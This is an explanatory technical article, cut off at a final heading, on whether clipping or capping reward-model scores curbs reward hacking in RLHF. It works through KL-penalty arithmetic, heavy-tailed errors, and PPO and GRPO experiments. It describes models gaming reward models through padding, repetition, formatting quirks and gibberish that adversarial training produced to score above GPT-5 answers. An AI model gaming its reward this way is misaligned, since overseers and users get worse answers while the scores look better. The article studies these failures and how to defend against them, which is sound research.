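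"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot finds a bug in the code that computes its reward and can collect a million points, a cap removes nearly all the gain. But a robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess can close its eyes. It then receives the normal reward for a clean office, and no cap can lower that reward without also lowering the reward for real cleaning.

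They also warned that a developer might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each mess it cleans, in an office with 20 messes. It can earn more by spilling things and cleaning them up. A cap of 1 point per step doesn't prevent this, since no single reward exceeds 1. A cap of 20 on the total does, but the developer has to know how many messes to expect. With the same cap, the robot would still gain by making 8 more messes in an office with 12, and would have no reason to clean the last 10 in an office with 30.

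Capping each reward is the same as capping the total when a language model gets one score per response, but the two can differ when the model earns a reward at each of several turns.

### The argument for a cap

The case for capping reward model scores has three premises:

1. Exploits, meaning bad responses that score well because of errors in the reward model, score far above ordinary responses.
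2. Training pulls the model toward a response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the others.
3. A cap removes the excess, and the pull goes with it.

The premise about outliers is a claim about reward models, and only experiments can settle it. The other two premises depend on the training objective, so they can be tested with arithmetic.

### What the KL penalty allows

Suppose training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is the penalty weight. The best possible policy has a simple form. Its probability for a response y is

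π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. For any policy q, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(q‖π*). The first term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*, so no other policy does better.

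Suppose the reference model writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses, and the exploit scores 20 while all other responses score 2. With β = 1, the exploit's weight is 0.0001 × e²⁰, or about 48,500, and the ordinary responses' combined weight is 0.9999 × e², or about 7.4. The table shows the exploit's probability under the best policy.

| Setting | Exploit's score after clipping | Exploit's share of responses |
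|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 0.01% |
| β = 1, no cap | 20 | over 99.9% |
| β = 1, cap at 5 | 5 | about 0.2% |
| β = 0.1, cap at 5 | 5 | over 99.9% |

With a penalty strength of β = 1, the cap works very well. But it leaves the exploit 3 points ahead, and at β = 0.1 that lead multiplies the exploit's odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The exploit takes over once β falls below about 0.33 with the cap, or about 2 without it, so the cap lets a developer use a penalty about six times weaker.

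A lemma in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) implies that if all scores lie in a range of width w, the best policy cannot raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(w/β).

This bound is useful only when w/β is small, and common settings make the bound enormous. At the β = 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a 3-point lead multiplies a response's odds by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. If the exploit were the only response to reach the cap, the best policy would produce almost nothing else.

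Real training stops far short of that policy, and a model can't learn from a response it never writes, so a cap can still help by slowing how fast the model learns an exploit. If the value network expects a score of 2, the exploit's advantage when it first turns up is 18 without a cap and 3 with one. In PPO, the pull toward the exploit is proportional to this advantage, before any later rescaling of the advantages. This doesn't hold for GRPO, whose group normalization already limits how much a single outlier can gain.

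### What a cap leaves in place

A cap has no effect on exploits that score below it. Suppose a padded answer scores 4, an honest one scores 3, and the reference model writes the honest one ten times as often as the padded one. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the padded answer about 2,200 times as often as the honest one, and a cap at 5 doesn't change that ratio.

A cap also gives an excellent honest response and an exploit the same reward when both score at or above the cap. How much this matters depends on how common each kind of response is. The next table extends the earlier example with excellent responses that score 8, which the reference model writes 1% of the time.

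| Response | Score | Reference model | β = 1, no cap | β = 1, cap at 5 | β = 0.1, cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 98.99% | 0.02% | 83.0% | almost 0% |
| Excellent | 8 | 1% | 0.06% | 16.8% | 99.0% |
| Exploit | 20 | 0.01% | 99.92% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Under the cap, excellent responses stay 100 times as common as exploits, because the best policy keeps responses with equal rewards in the same proportions as the reference model. The result at β = 0.1 is far better than in the first example, where the exploit dominated because no honest response reached the cap. When good responses can reach the cap, the model can get the maximum reward without exploiting errors in the reward model.

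The reverse happens if the exploit is common in the reference model's answers. If the reference model pads 5% of its answers and writes an excellent one 1% of the time, and both kinds reach the cap, the best policy will produce five padded answers for every excellent one. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a study of ways to steer a model's answers after training, describes the tail of a bounded reward by how densely responses cluster near the maximum. Whether a cap helps also depends on which responses are near the maximum and how many of them are good.

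A cap also cannot correct a reward model that is wrong on average. If the reward model gives every answer with bullet points one extra point, and most answers score between 0 and 4, a cap at 5 removes almost none of the error. Training will still produce more bullet points, and no single score will look suspicious.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. A capped reward model is therefore still hackable, unless the cap is so low that every response gets the same score and the language model learns nothing.

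Capping can make even a perfect reward hackable. If responses A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 2 and 5, and a reward model scores them exactly right, a cap at 2 changes their scores to 1, 2 and 2. A policy that always writes B then gets 2, while one that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5, even though its true average quality is 3 and the first policy's is 2. The theorem shows only that such pairs of policies exist, not whether training will move from the better one to the worse one.

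### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the strongest theoretical argument for bounding scores. It treats the reward model's score as the sum of true quality and an error. It shows that whether a KL penalty is enough to keep the error from dominating the score depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more, because each of those responses scores above t. As t grows, the policy differs from the reference model on a smaller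 fraction of responses.

The table works this out for c = 10. The heavy-tailed distribution exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the light-tailed one with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, raising the average score by 10 points requires about 10 units of KL divergence, however rare the exploit is. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero as the exploit gets rarer. A policy that produces an extreme exploit once in 100,000 responses is almost identical to the reference model, so its true quality is no better, but its average score is at least 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops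 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A cap on scores prevents this failure because a rare exploit can no longer earn an enormous score. If ordinary responses score 2 and the cap is 5, an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses can raise the average by at most 0.00003 points. Raising the average by 1 point would require a third of all responses to score 5, and a change that large would noticeably increase the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward function as one way to prevent the problem.

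The cap has to apply to each response's score rather than to the average. A bounded function of the average score would leave the policy little to gain once the average is high, but Kwa and colleagues argue that this makes things worse when errors are heavy-tailed. At that point the policy can improve only by reducing its KL divergence, and rare, extreme exploits keep the average high with the least divergence.

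The size of the bound matters just as much. A language model with a limited response length can write only finitely many responses, so every real reward model already has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues point this out, and treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it fits a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values. A cap at a million would bound the scores but would not stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

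Their guarantee for light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of true quality. If they are, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. In practice errors and quality are probably related. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for still higher scores stops improving quality. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why earlier OpenAI experiments found overoptimization even though the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. If so, most overoptimization in language models has little to do with heavy tails, and a cap that rules out heavy tails won't stop it.

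They also warn that clipping can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, clipping would leave a stock-trading agent with no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. They cite Atari's clipping to a fixed range in a passage about harmless changes to the reward, which is too generous given how clipping affected play in Ms. Pac-Man and Centipede.

Another solution is to change the penalty and leave the scores alone, which keeps the information that a cap would destroy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. One version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, it comes to about 9.2,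 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty now rises as the exploit gets rarer, instead of falling. They proved that limiting this divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed scores and adversarial token sequences, stronger versions of the penalty limited extreme scores better than KL did and kept the reward model closer to their stand-in for true quality.

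### Do exploits really score far above ordinary responses?

Average scores are a poor guide to whether a cap stops a model from exploiting reward-model errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing averages misses disagreements between a reward model and the true reward at the high end of the score range, where they influence training most. To find these disagreements, researchers have to sample very many responses or search for high scores directly.

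Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short responses written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier could have indicated a heavier tail. They then used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a sequence to raise its score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Its probability under the reference model was so low that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A cap at 5 would not have changed its score. They could search only a minute fraction of the possible sequences, so they did not rule out worse exploits.

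Better searches have since found such errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. They trained a language model to write responses, replaced each token with another by a fixed rule, and had the reward model score the resulting gibberish. That score was the language model's reward. In one version, the two models had different vocabularies, so the same token number stood for different text in each. In the other, the models shared a vocabulary, and the rule shuffled its tokens.

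| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, different vocabularies | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Between 93% and 100% of the gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens almost never did, so the reward models do not give high scores to just any strange text. On the Llama-based model, the exploits are clearly outliers, as the argument for a cap requires.

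Even so, a cap would have trouble separating the gibberish from good answers. GPT-5's answers to two of the prompts scored 28.75 and 30.63 on the Llama-based model, so a cap at 20 would give them the same score as the gibberish. On the Qwen-based model, two gibberish answers scored 20.75 and 15.56, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts scored 18.50 and 14.38. A cap at 16 would lower the score of GPT-5's answer to the first prompt but not the score of the gibberish for the second. The zero point differs between prompts, so the same score can be excellent for one and mediocre for another.

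These attacks probably find more high-scoring bad responses than ordinary training would. Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned off the KL penalty, and the token replacement let a fluent model produce gibberish that it would almost never write by itself. In one test, the gibberish scored below the GPT-5 average for the first 1,792 tokens, and its score jumped from about 7 to above 30 only at the full length of 2,048 tokens.

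Some responses also exploit errors in the reward model without receiving unusually high scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored above its average for the prompt but a second reward model scored very low, a disagreement that often indicates a bad response. In a synthetic test, they used a third reward model as the measure of true quality. It scored these responses much lower than ordinary ones, while the target model scored both groups similarly. A cap would affect these responses only if it were low enough to reduce ordinary scores too.

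They also attacked three large reward models that did well on RewardBench. The reward models scored the adversarial responses higher than the ordinary ones, but human judges preferred the ordinary response in 100% of pairs for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

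Bukharin and colleagues required only above-average scores, so their search had little pressure toward outliers. It shows that exploits with normal scores are easy to find, but not how common they are in ordinary training. A comparison run with no adversarial goal gives better evidence on that. They trained a model against the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts met their strict standard for an exploit, which required an above-average score from the target and a very low one from the stand-in. Many of the other responses were good answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

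In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that several ordinary PPO training runs started to lose quality once the average score passed about 6. This fits the idea that high scores are less trustworthy, but an average above 6 means that the whole distribution moved up, not just a few extreme outliers.

They also compared the reward model's predictions with the judgments of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. They used the difference between two scores to compute the predicted probability that people would prefer the trained model's response to the reference model's. This prediction matched the win rate in DeepSeek-V3's judgments until it reached about 0.8, and beyond that the win rate suddenly fell. For a single comparison, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The reward model was small and picked the better response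 in about 70% of test pairs, so a stronger one might stay reliable at higher predicted probabilities. But if this pattern is typical, a cap would have to be close to the scores of ordinary responses to exclude the unreliable range.

Exploits may be easier to recognize from the reward model's internal representations of responses than from their scores. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that, across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that exploited their own reward model had representations far from those of the reference model's responses. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between a point and the center of a group, adjusted for correlations between dimensions. They penalized large distances during training instead of capping scores. A response can be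 an outlier by this measure and still score 4, so a cap would miss it.

Only some exploits get unusually high scores, mainly those found when researchers search hard for the highest possible score. Milder exploits, such as padding, repetition and odd formatting, often score within the range of good answers.

### Why a moving window keeps rising

The examples so far use a fixed ceiling, but some methods use a moving window. Fu and colleagues tested both. Their fixed ceiling replaces a score r with min(r, 5), and their moving window clips r to the range from μ − s to μ + s, where μ is the running mean and s the running standard deviation.

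Suppose the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The window's upper limit is then 3, so an exploit that scores 20 earns 3, less than the 5 it would earn under the fixed ceiling. If training then raises the mean to 6, the upper limit and the exploit's reward both rise to 7.

| Mean of recent scores | Window | Reward for a score of 3 | Reward for a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
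| 6 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 11 to 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Any, with a fixed ceiling of 5 | | 3 | 5 |

The model still has an incentive to raise its scores at every stage, because a response can always earn up to one standard deviation more than the current average. A model whose mean score rises from 2 to 6 earns 4 more points per response, as it would without clipping. The window limits how much a single response can gain, but not how far the average score can rise over thousands of updates.

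With a fixed ceiling, the model has no incentive to seek higher scores once every response scores above 5. All responses then earn the same clipped score, so the KL penalty is the only part of the reward that differs between them, and it favors responses that are more like the reference model's.

An outlier can also raise the limit meant to contain it. If nine responses score 2 and one scores 20, the mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 5.4, so a window that extends one standard deviation above the mean of these ten scores would reach 9.2. Running statistics over many batches reduce this effect, but it grows again if exploits become common.

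By this reasoning, a moving window should slow exploitation but not stop it, and the window did not stop it in Fu and colleagues' training runs.

The attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues shows how much a model's scores can rise when training uses only relative scores. They trained with GRPO on groups of eight responses, which kept every response's advantage below about 2.5, whatever its score. The average score of the shuffled gibberish still rose from −18.15 to 43.78 during training, because a response only had to outscore the other seven in its group to get the largest advantage at each update.

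## What happened when clipped scores were tested in language-model training?

Few published experiments have compared clipped with unclipped reward model scores in language-model training. Two teams clipped scores to a range around the recent average, and both times the model kept drifting toward higher scores. One team also tried fixed ceilings, which reduced the damage, as did a stronger KL penalty. The models were small, and many of the results exist only as training curves.

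### Several clip ranges on a 7-billion-parameter model

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues studied why PPO so often fails on language models. They trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 prompts that invite harmful answers. With plain PPO, the scores rose and the training losses looked healthy, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 found that higher scores meant better answers. The collapsed model wrote longer and more predictable responses, and its score distribution developed a long tail of inflated scores, which clipping should be able to remove.

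The researchers normalized each score and then clipped it to between −δ and δ standard deviations. They credit this rule to the 2015 DQN paper, although the Atari agents clipped rewards without normalizing them. They tried several values of δ, including 0.3. If scores are normally distributed, a δ of 0.3 clips about 76% of them to either 0.3 or −0.3. The model can then learn little more from the reward than whether a response beat the recent average.

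The clipped runs were steadier than plain PPO. Early in training, the clip range made little difference. Later, the runs with wider ranges moved further from the starting model and reached higher scores, but Zheng and colleagues warned that higher scores did not imply better human ratings. Even with δ = 0.3, the measures they tracked kept climbing, and they expected that run to collapse too if it went on longer. Because the rule subtracts the recent mean, its limits rise along with the scores.

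They didn't publish human ratings for each clip range. They based their claim that wider ranges brought no benefit on the general mismatch they had seen between scores and quality, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. They also ran these tests on a subset of their data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare the methods.

Two alternatives to clipping rewards did no better. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of their rolling sum, as PPO code for simulated robots does, left training about as unstable as before. Clipping the advantages steadied training much as clipping the rewards did, but the right limit was harder to find.

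A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 worked better than any of these. It was one of only two constraints that kept training stable for long. The other, a bonus for varied output, failed when its limit was off by 10%. With the penalty, the answers improved considerably while the model stayed very close to the reference model. Anthropic had earlier seen no significant effect with a weight of 0.001, which isn't surprising for a penalty 50 times weaker.

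Zheng and colleagues advised developers to clip loosely and use other constraints as well. Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the rewards, subtracts a KL penalty and trains the value network before the policy starts to change. Training with PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On prompts that invite harmful answers, human raters preferred the trained English model in 62% of comparisons and the model it started from in 5%. On requests for help, they preferred the trained model in 44% and the starting model in 30%.

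These ratings support PPO-max as a whole, but the comparison did not include a version without clipping. Clipping may have added little, since the KL penalty kept training stable by itself.

### Gemma and Llama with a weak KL penalty

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2025. They used two language models, Llama3-8B and Google's small open model Gemma2-2B, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback-Binarized (about 33,000 training examples) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (about 43,000). For each combination of model and dataset, they trained a starting model and a reward model, then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts with different ways of turning a score into a reward.

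Their settings made overoptimization likely. The weight on the KL penalty was 0.005, a tenth of the one Zheng and colleagues used, and they tuned the other settings so that the reward model score would keep growing. This makes the experiment a hard test of any defense against overoptimization, but a developer who uses a stronger penalty may never see such a severe collapse.

They saved ten versions of the model, called checkpoints, during each run and tested each on 256 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared every answer with the starting model's answer twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a model acting as judge can favor an answer for its position. They also ran two benchmarks with the same judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-corrected win rate against the starting model, whose own rate is 50% by definition. MT-Bench grades two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

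The table shows the results for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback. The moving window is the one-standard-deviation version described above. The min-max rule rescales scores so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The sigmoid rule subtracts the score of a reference model's response and maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1.

| Method | Win rate after one epoch | Response length | MT-Bench after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint | MT-Bench at best checkpoint |
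|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 | 70.5% | 4.94 |
| Normalization, no clipping | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 | 69.9% | 4.90 |
| Moving window | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 | 70.6% | 4.92 |
| Min-max rule | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 | 69.0% | 4.81 |
| Sigmoid rule | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 | 69.4% | 4.89 |

After one epoch of training with scores clipped to a moving window, the model's answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's, and the judge never preferred them once it had corrected for length.

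Fu and colleagues printed some answers from plain PPO after one epoch, which illustrate a win rate near zero. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, Gemma2-2B wrote about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. In a less extreme failure, a user asked what salty things go into oatmeal, and Llama3-8B gave a long list of foods and then recommended eight hours of sleep. A judge biased toward some writing styles could shift a win rate by several points, but bias is unlikely to explain a fall from 50% to zero.

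Clipping the score after applying the length penalty may have made the clipped model's answers longer. The code subtracted 0.01 points for each token beyond 300 and then clipped the result. Suppose the clipping window runs from 5 to 7 and a 700-token response has a raw score of 12. The penalty lowers the score to 8 and clipping lowers it to 7, the same reward the response would have earned without the penalty. Clipping after subtracting a KL penalty weakens that penalty in the same way. The order of these steps can't be the whole explanation, because the run with normalization and no clipping produced answers just as long.

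### Fixed ceilings

Fu and colleagues also trained with fixed ceilings, such as 5, for two epochs. Lowering the ceiling raised the win rate and lowered the reward model score, and raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

The ceiling of 5 probably worked because it was below the scores at which quality began to fall. Quality began to fall near an average score of 6 with normalization and the moving window as well as with plain PPO. A ceiling of 5 gives no extra reward for reaching that range, but a moving window still does. The runs that did best after one epoch, which used the min-max and sigmoid rules, never went above 6.

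This is encouraging for fixed ceilings, but the evidence is limited. The paper shows training curves for the ceilings but no benchmark scores, so it isn't clear whether a good ceiling would match the 70.8% that the sigmoid rule reached. It also doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The threshold of 6 is specific to one kind of reward model. Another kind may have a different zero point, so a ceiling of 5 might have no effect on its scores.

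### Bounded rewards or a stronger KL penalty?

Fu and colleagues concluded that the reward in reinforcement learning should be bounded, but their results only partly fit that principle. The moving window bounds every reward at any given moment and still failed. The min-max rule did well for one epoch, but it only rescales the scores, so an extra point adds the same amount to the reward whether the score is low or high.

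A simpler explanation is that these rules change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the score. Fu and colleagues' code rescales the advantages, so multiplying the whole reward by a constant has little direct effect on the policy. But the code doesn't shrink the KL penalty along with the score. If a rule makes an extra point of score worth a sixteenth as much, the penalty becomes 16 times stronger relative to the score.

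The next table uses invented but plausible numbers. Recent scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the lowest and highest scores so far are −6 and 10, and the reference response scores 2. Each cell shows how much the KL divergence would have to grow to cancel the gain from a higher score. In the last column, the mean rises to 6 and the other numbers stay the same.

| Method | Score rises from 4 to 6 | Later, score rises from 6 to 8 |
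|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, KL weight 0.005 | 400 | 400 |
| Normalization, no clipping | 200 | 200 |
| Moving window | 400 | 400 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | 200 | 0 |
| Min-max rule | 25 | 25 |
| Sigmoid rule | 20 | 3 |
| Plain PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

With the moving window, the model has as much reason to raise its score as it does with plain PPO, which fits the collapse of both. The min-max rule has nearly the same effect as raising the KL weight to 0.1. It held up for one epoch, but when Fu and colleagues trained for two, it began to overoptimize. That is what we should expect if the incentive to climb is weaker but never goes away. The fixed ceiling and the sigmoid rule nearly remove the incentive at high scores, and the sigmoid rule was the only one of the three best methods to last two epochs in this setting. (The third was an average of several reward models.)

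The shape of the reward may also matter. The sigmoid rule and plain PPO with a KL weight of 0.1 reached similar reward model scores, but the sigmoid rule had the higher win rate throughout. Fu and colleagues also think bounded rewards are easier for the value network to predict, and the network's loss was steadier with the sigmoid rule than with plain PPO.

The same arithmetic applies to PPO-max. If scores run from −0.3 to 0.3 and the KL weight is 0.05, a divergence of 12 cancels the largest possible gain. With a range of −5 to 5, it takes 200. A tight clip range therefore makes any KL penalty much stronger, and some of the apparent benefit of clipping may come from the penalty. Fu and colleagues' result does not show that PPO-max would fail, because they tested the moving window with a KL weight of 0.005, and their tables don't show how it would do at 0.05.

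Miao and colleagues agree that KL penalties reduce reward hacking, but argue that penalties on individual tokens restrict the model so much that quality falls. Fu and colleagues instead found that a larger penalty weight raised the win rate, but they started from a weight so low that the model was collapsing.

### Clipping did not raise the peak

The best checkpoints look very different from the final ones. Plain PPO reached a win rate of 70.5% before it collapsed, and the moving window reached 70.6%. The best checkpoints of all nine methods had win rates between 69.0% and 72.2%.

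Differences of a point or two are too small to rank the methods. The sigmoid rule scored 70.8% after one epoch but only 69.4% at the checkpoint labeled best, because Fu and colleagues picked that checkpoint by its win rate on the 256 test prompts. With 256 prompts and a true win rate of 70%, the standard error is about 3 points.

Fu and colleagues argue that the peaks are equal because reshaping the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, that is true for a rule like the sigmoid, which never reverses or ties two scores. With a KL penalty, compressing the scores changes which policy is best. A fixed ceiling ties all scores above it, even without the penalty. The peaks are more probably equal because bounds matter mostly at high scores, and the model performs best before its scores get that high.

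So a developer who can tell when quality peaks could use plain PPO and stop training there. Checking ten checkpoints as Fu and colleagues did takes 5,120 judgments, which are cheap from a language model but expensive from people. A bound on the reward is more useful to developers who can't check often or don't trust their judge.

Results were more mixed for the other combinations of model and dataset. With Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, the sigmoid rule's win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but even this rule led to overoptimization near the end of the epoch. The results for these combinations appear only as curves, so the collapse to 0.0% under the moving window is an exact figure for only one small model on one dataset.

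Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, with groups of five responses, and reported no reward hacking. The win rate fell late in training, but the reward model score fell with it. They did not include a clipped condition, so the experiment did not test clipping within groups. The result also doesn't show that GRPO is safe in general, since the gibberish attack described above used GRPO.

### Limiting the average score

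Another approach caps the average score rather than individual scores. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, compares the wording of a reply with that of a reference reply. A second measures whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

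They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Each time, true quality rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward value where quality starts to fall the proxy point. Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of values for both together differed from the two proxy points found separately. A limit chosen for one reward model may therefore be wrong once a developer adds another.

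Their method trains the model to stay as close as possible to its starting point while bringing the average of each reward to its proxy point. Training adjusts a weight on each reward. If the proxy point for the intent reward is 0.48 and the average is 0.45, the weight grows and training favors replies with the right intent. If the average overshoots to 0.50, the weight shrinks. In one version the weight can turn negative, so that training pushes the average back down, whereas a fixed ceiling only removes the incentive to go higher.

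Over five random seeds, this version and a looser one that only required each average to reach its target produced better output than PPO with fixed weights. The version with negative weights did slightly better by the end and stayed more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a method closer to a cap, which maximized the combined reward while keeping each average below its limit. It did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

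It mattered a lot where the limit was set. Targets 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value, and targets 10% too high led to overoptimization. Finding the targets took ten training runs and a measure of true quality, but a later version adjusted them within a single run by checking quality along the way.

The experiment reports several seeds, but GPT-2 is tiny and the measure of true quality is itself a set of automatic scores. The experiment also could not test the effect of heavy-tailed scores, because METEOR scores never exceed 1. With heavy-tailed scores, a method that minimizes divergence for a given average would favor the rare, extreme exploits that Kwa and colleagues described, so a developer who used the method with an unbounded reward model would have good reason to cap individual scores too.

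Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that limiting the reward keeps the model near its starting point, because the limit takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. They sorted responses by whether every token was possible in its position given the reward model's training data. They also checked how often the reward model agreed with a stronger model that stood in for human judgment. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs of responses that passed the token test and 58.1% of pairs that failed it, which is not much better than guessing. Failing responses became more common as training went on.

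Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. They report that it beat the alternatives they tried, including a version of Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training with a single learned reward model. They developed the method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The gap in agreement is still useful, because it suggests that the kind of text a model writes is a better guide than a single cutoff to whether its score can be trusted.

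### Newer tests

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the defenses against overoptimization, along with tighter limits on how far a policy may move and early stopping. But new tests of clipped reward model scores seem scarce. The 2026 experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, described above, clipped a reward for progress at each step, not the score of a reward model trained on preferences.

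Nobody appears to have repeated Fu and colleagues' comparison on a much larger model. The most informative repeat would test several fixed ceilings at several KL weights, use multiple seeds and have people judge the answers. If a ceiling still helped at the KL weight that worked best without one, that would be good evidence that clipping has a benefit that a stronger KL penalty can't provide.

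## What does clipping throw away, and how is the range chosen?

A ceiling gives the same reward to every response that scores above it. Some of the score differences this discards are errors in the reward model, and others are real gains in quality. The best ceiling depends on which kind is more common, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine that.

### Saturation

Suppose a language model writes four responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them 6, 7, 9 and 20, and the reward is clipped at a maximum of 5. All four responses get 5, an effect called saturation, so only the KL penalty still differs between them. The table uses assumed penalties of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 points and assumes a value network that predicts the same reward for every response. The PPO code then whitens the advantages.

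| Raw score | Clipped score | KL penalty | Reward with the ceiling | Whitened advantage, no ceiling | Whitened advantage, ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.71 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −0.61 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | −1.43 |

Without the ceiling, the update favors the response that scored 20 over all the others, but the ceiling reverses the order. If the score of 20 came from an exploit, this is the correction the developer wanted. But the response that scored 9 now ranks below the one that scored 6. If the response that scored 9 was better, the update pushes the model toward worse answers that look more like the reference model's.

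Whitening also makes this push independent of the penalty's weight. With a weight ten times smaller, the penalties would run from 0.05 to 0.3 and the last column would be the same. So a developer who picked a weak KL penalty to let the model move freely would get a strong one whenever a whole batch saturated. Most real batches contain some unsaturated responses, which makes the effect smaller.

In GRPO, the four advantages would all be 0. If the training loss includes the KL term, only that term then affects the update, and it pulls the model back toward the reference model. If the developer has turned off the KL term, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

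A smooth bound levels off more gradually than a hard clip. When the reference response scores 5, the sigmoid rule that Fu and colleagues tested turns the four scores into 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. The response that scored 9 still gets a higher reward than the one that scored 6, but the one that scored 20 still ranks first.

### One ceiling for every prompt

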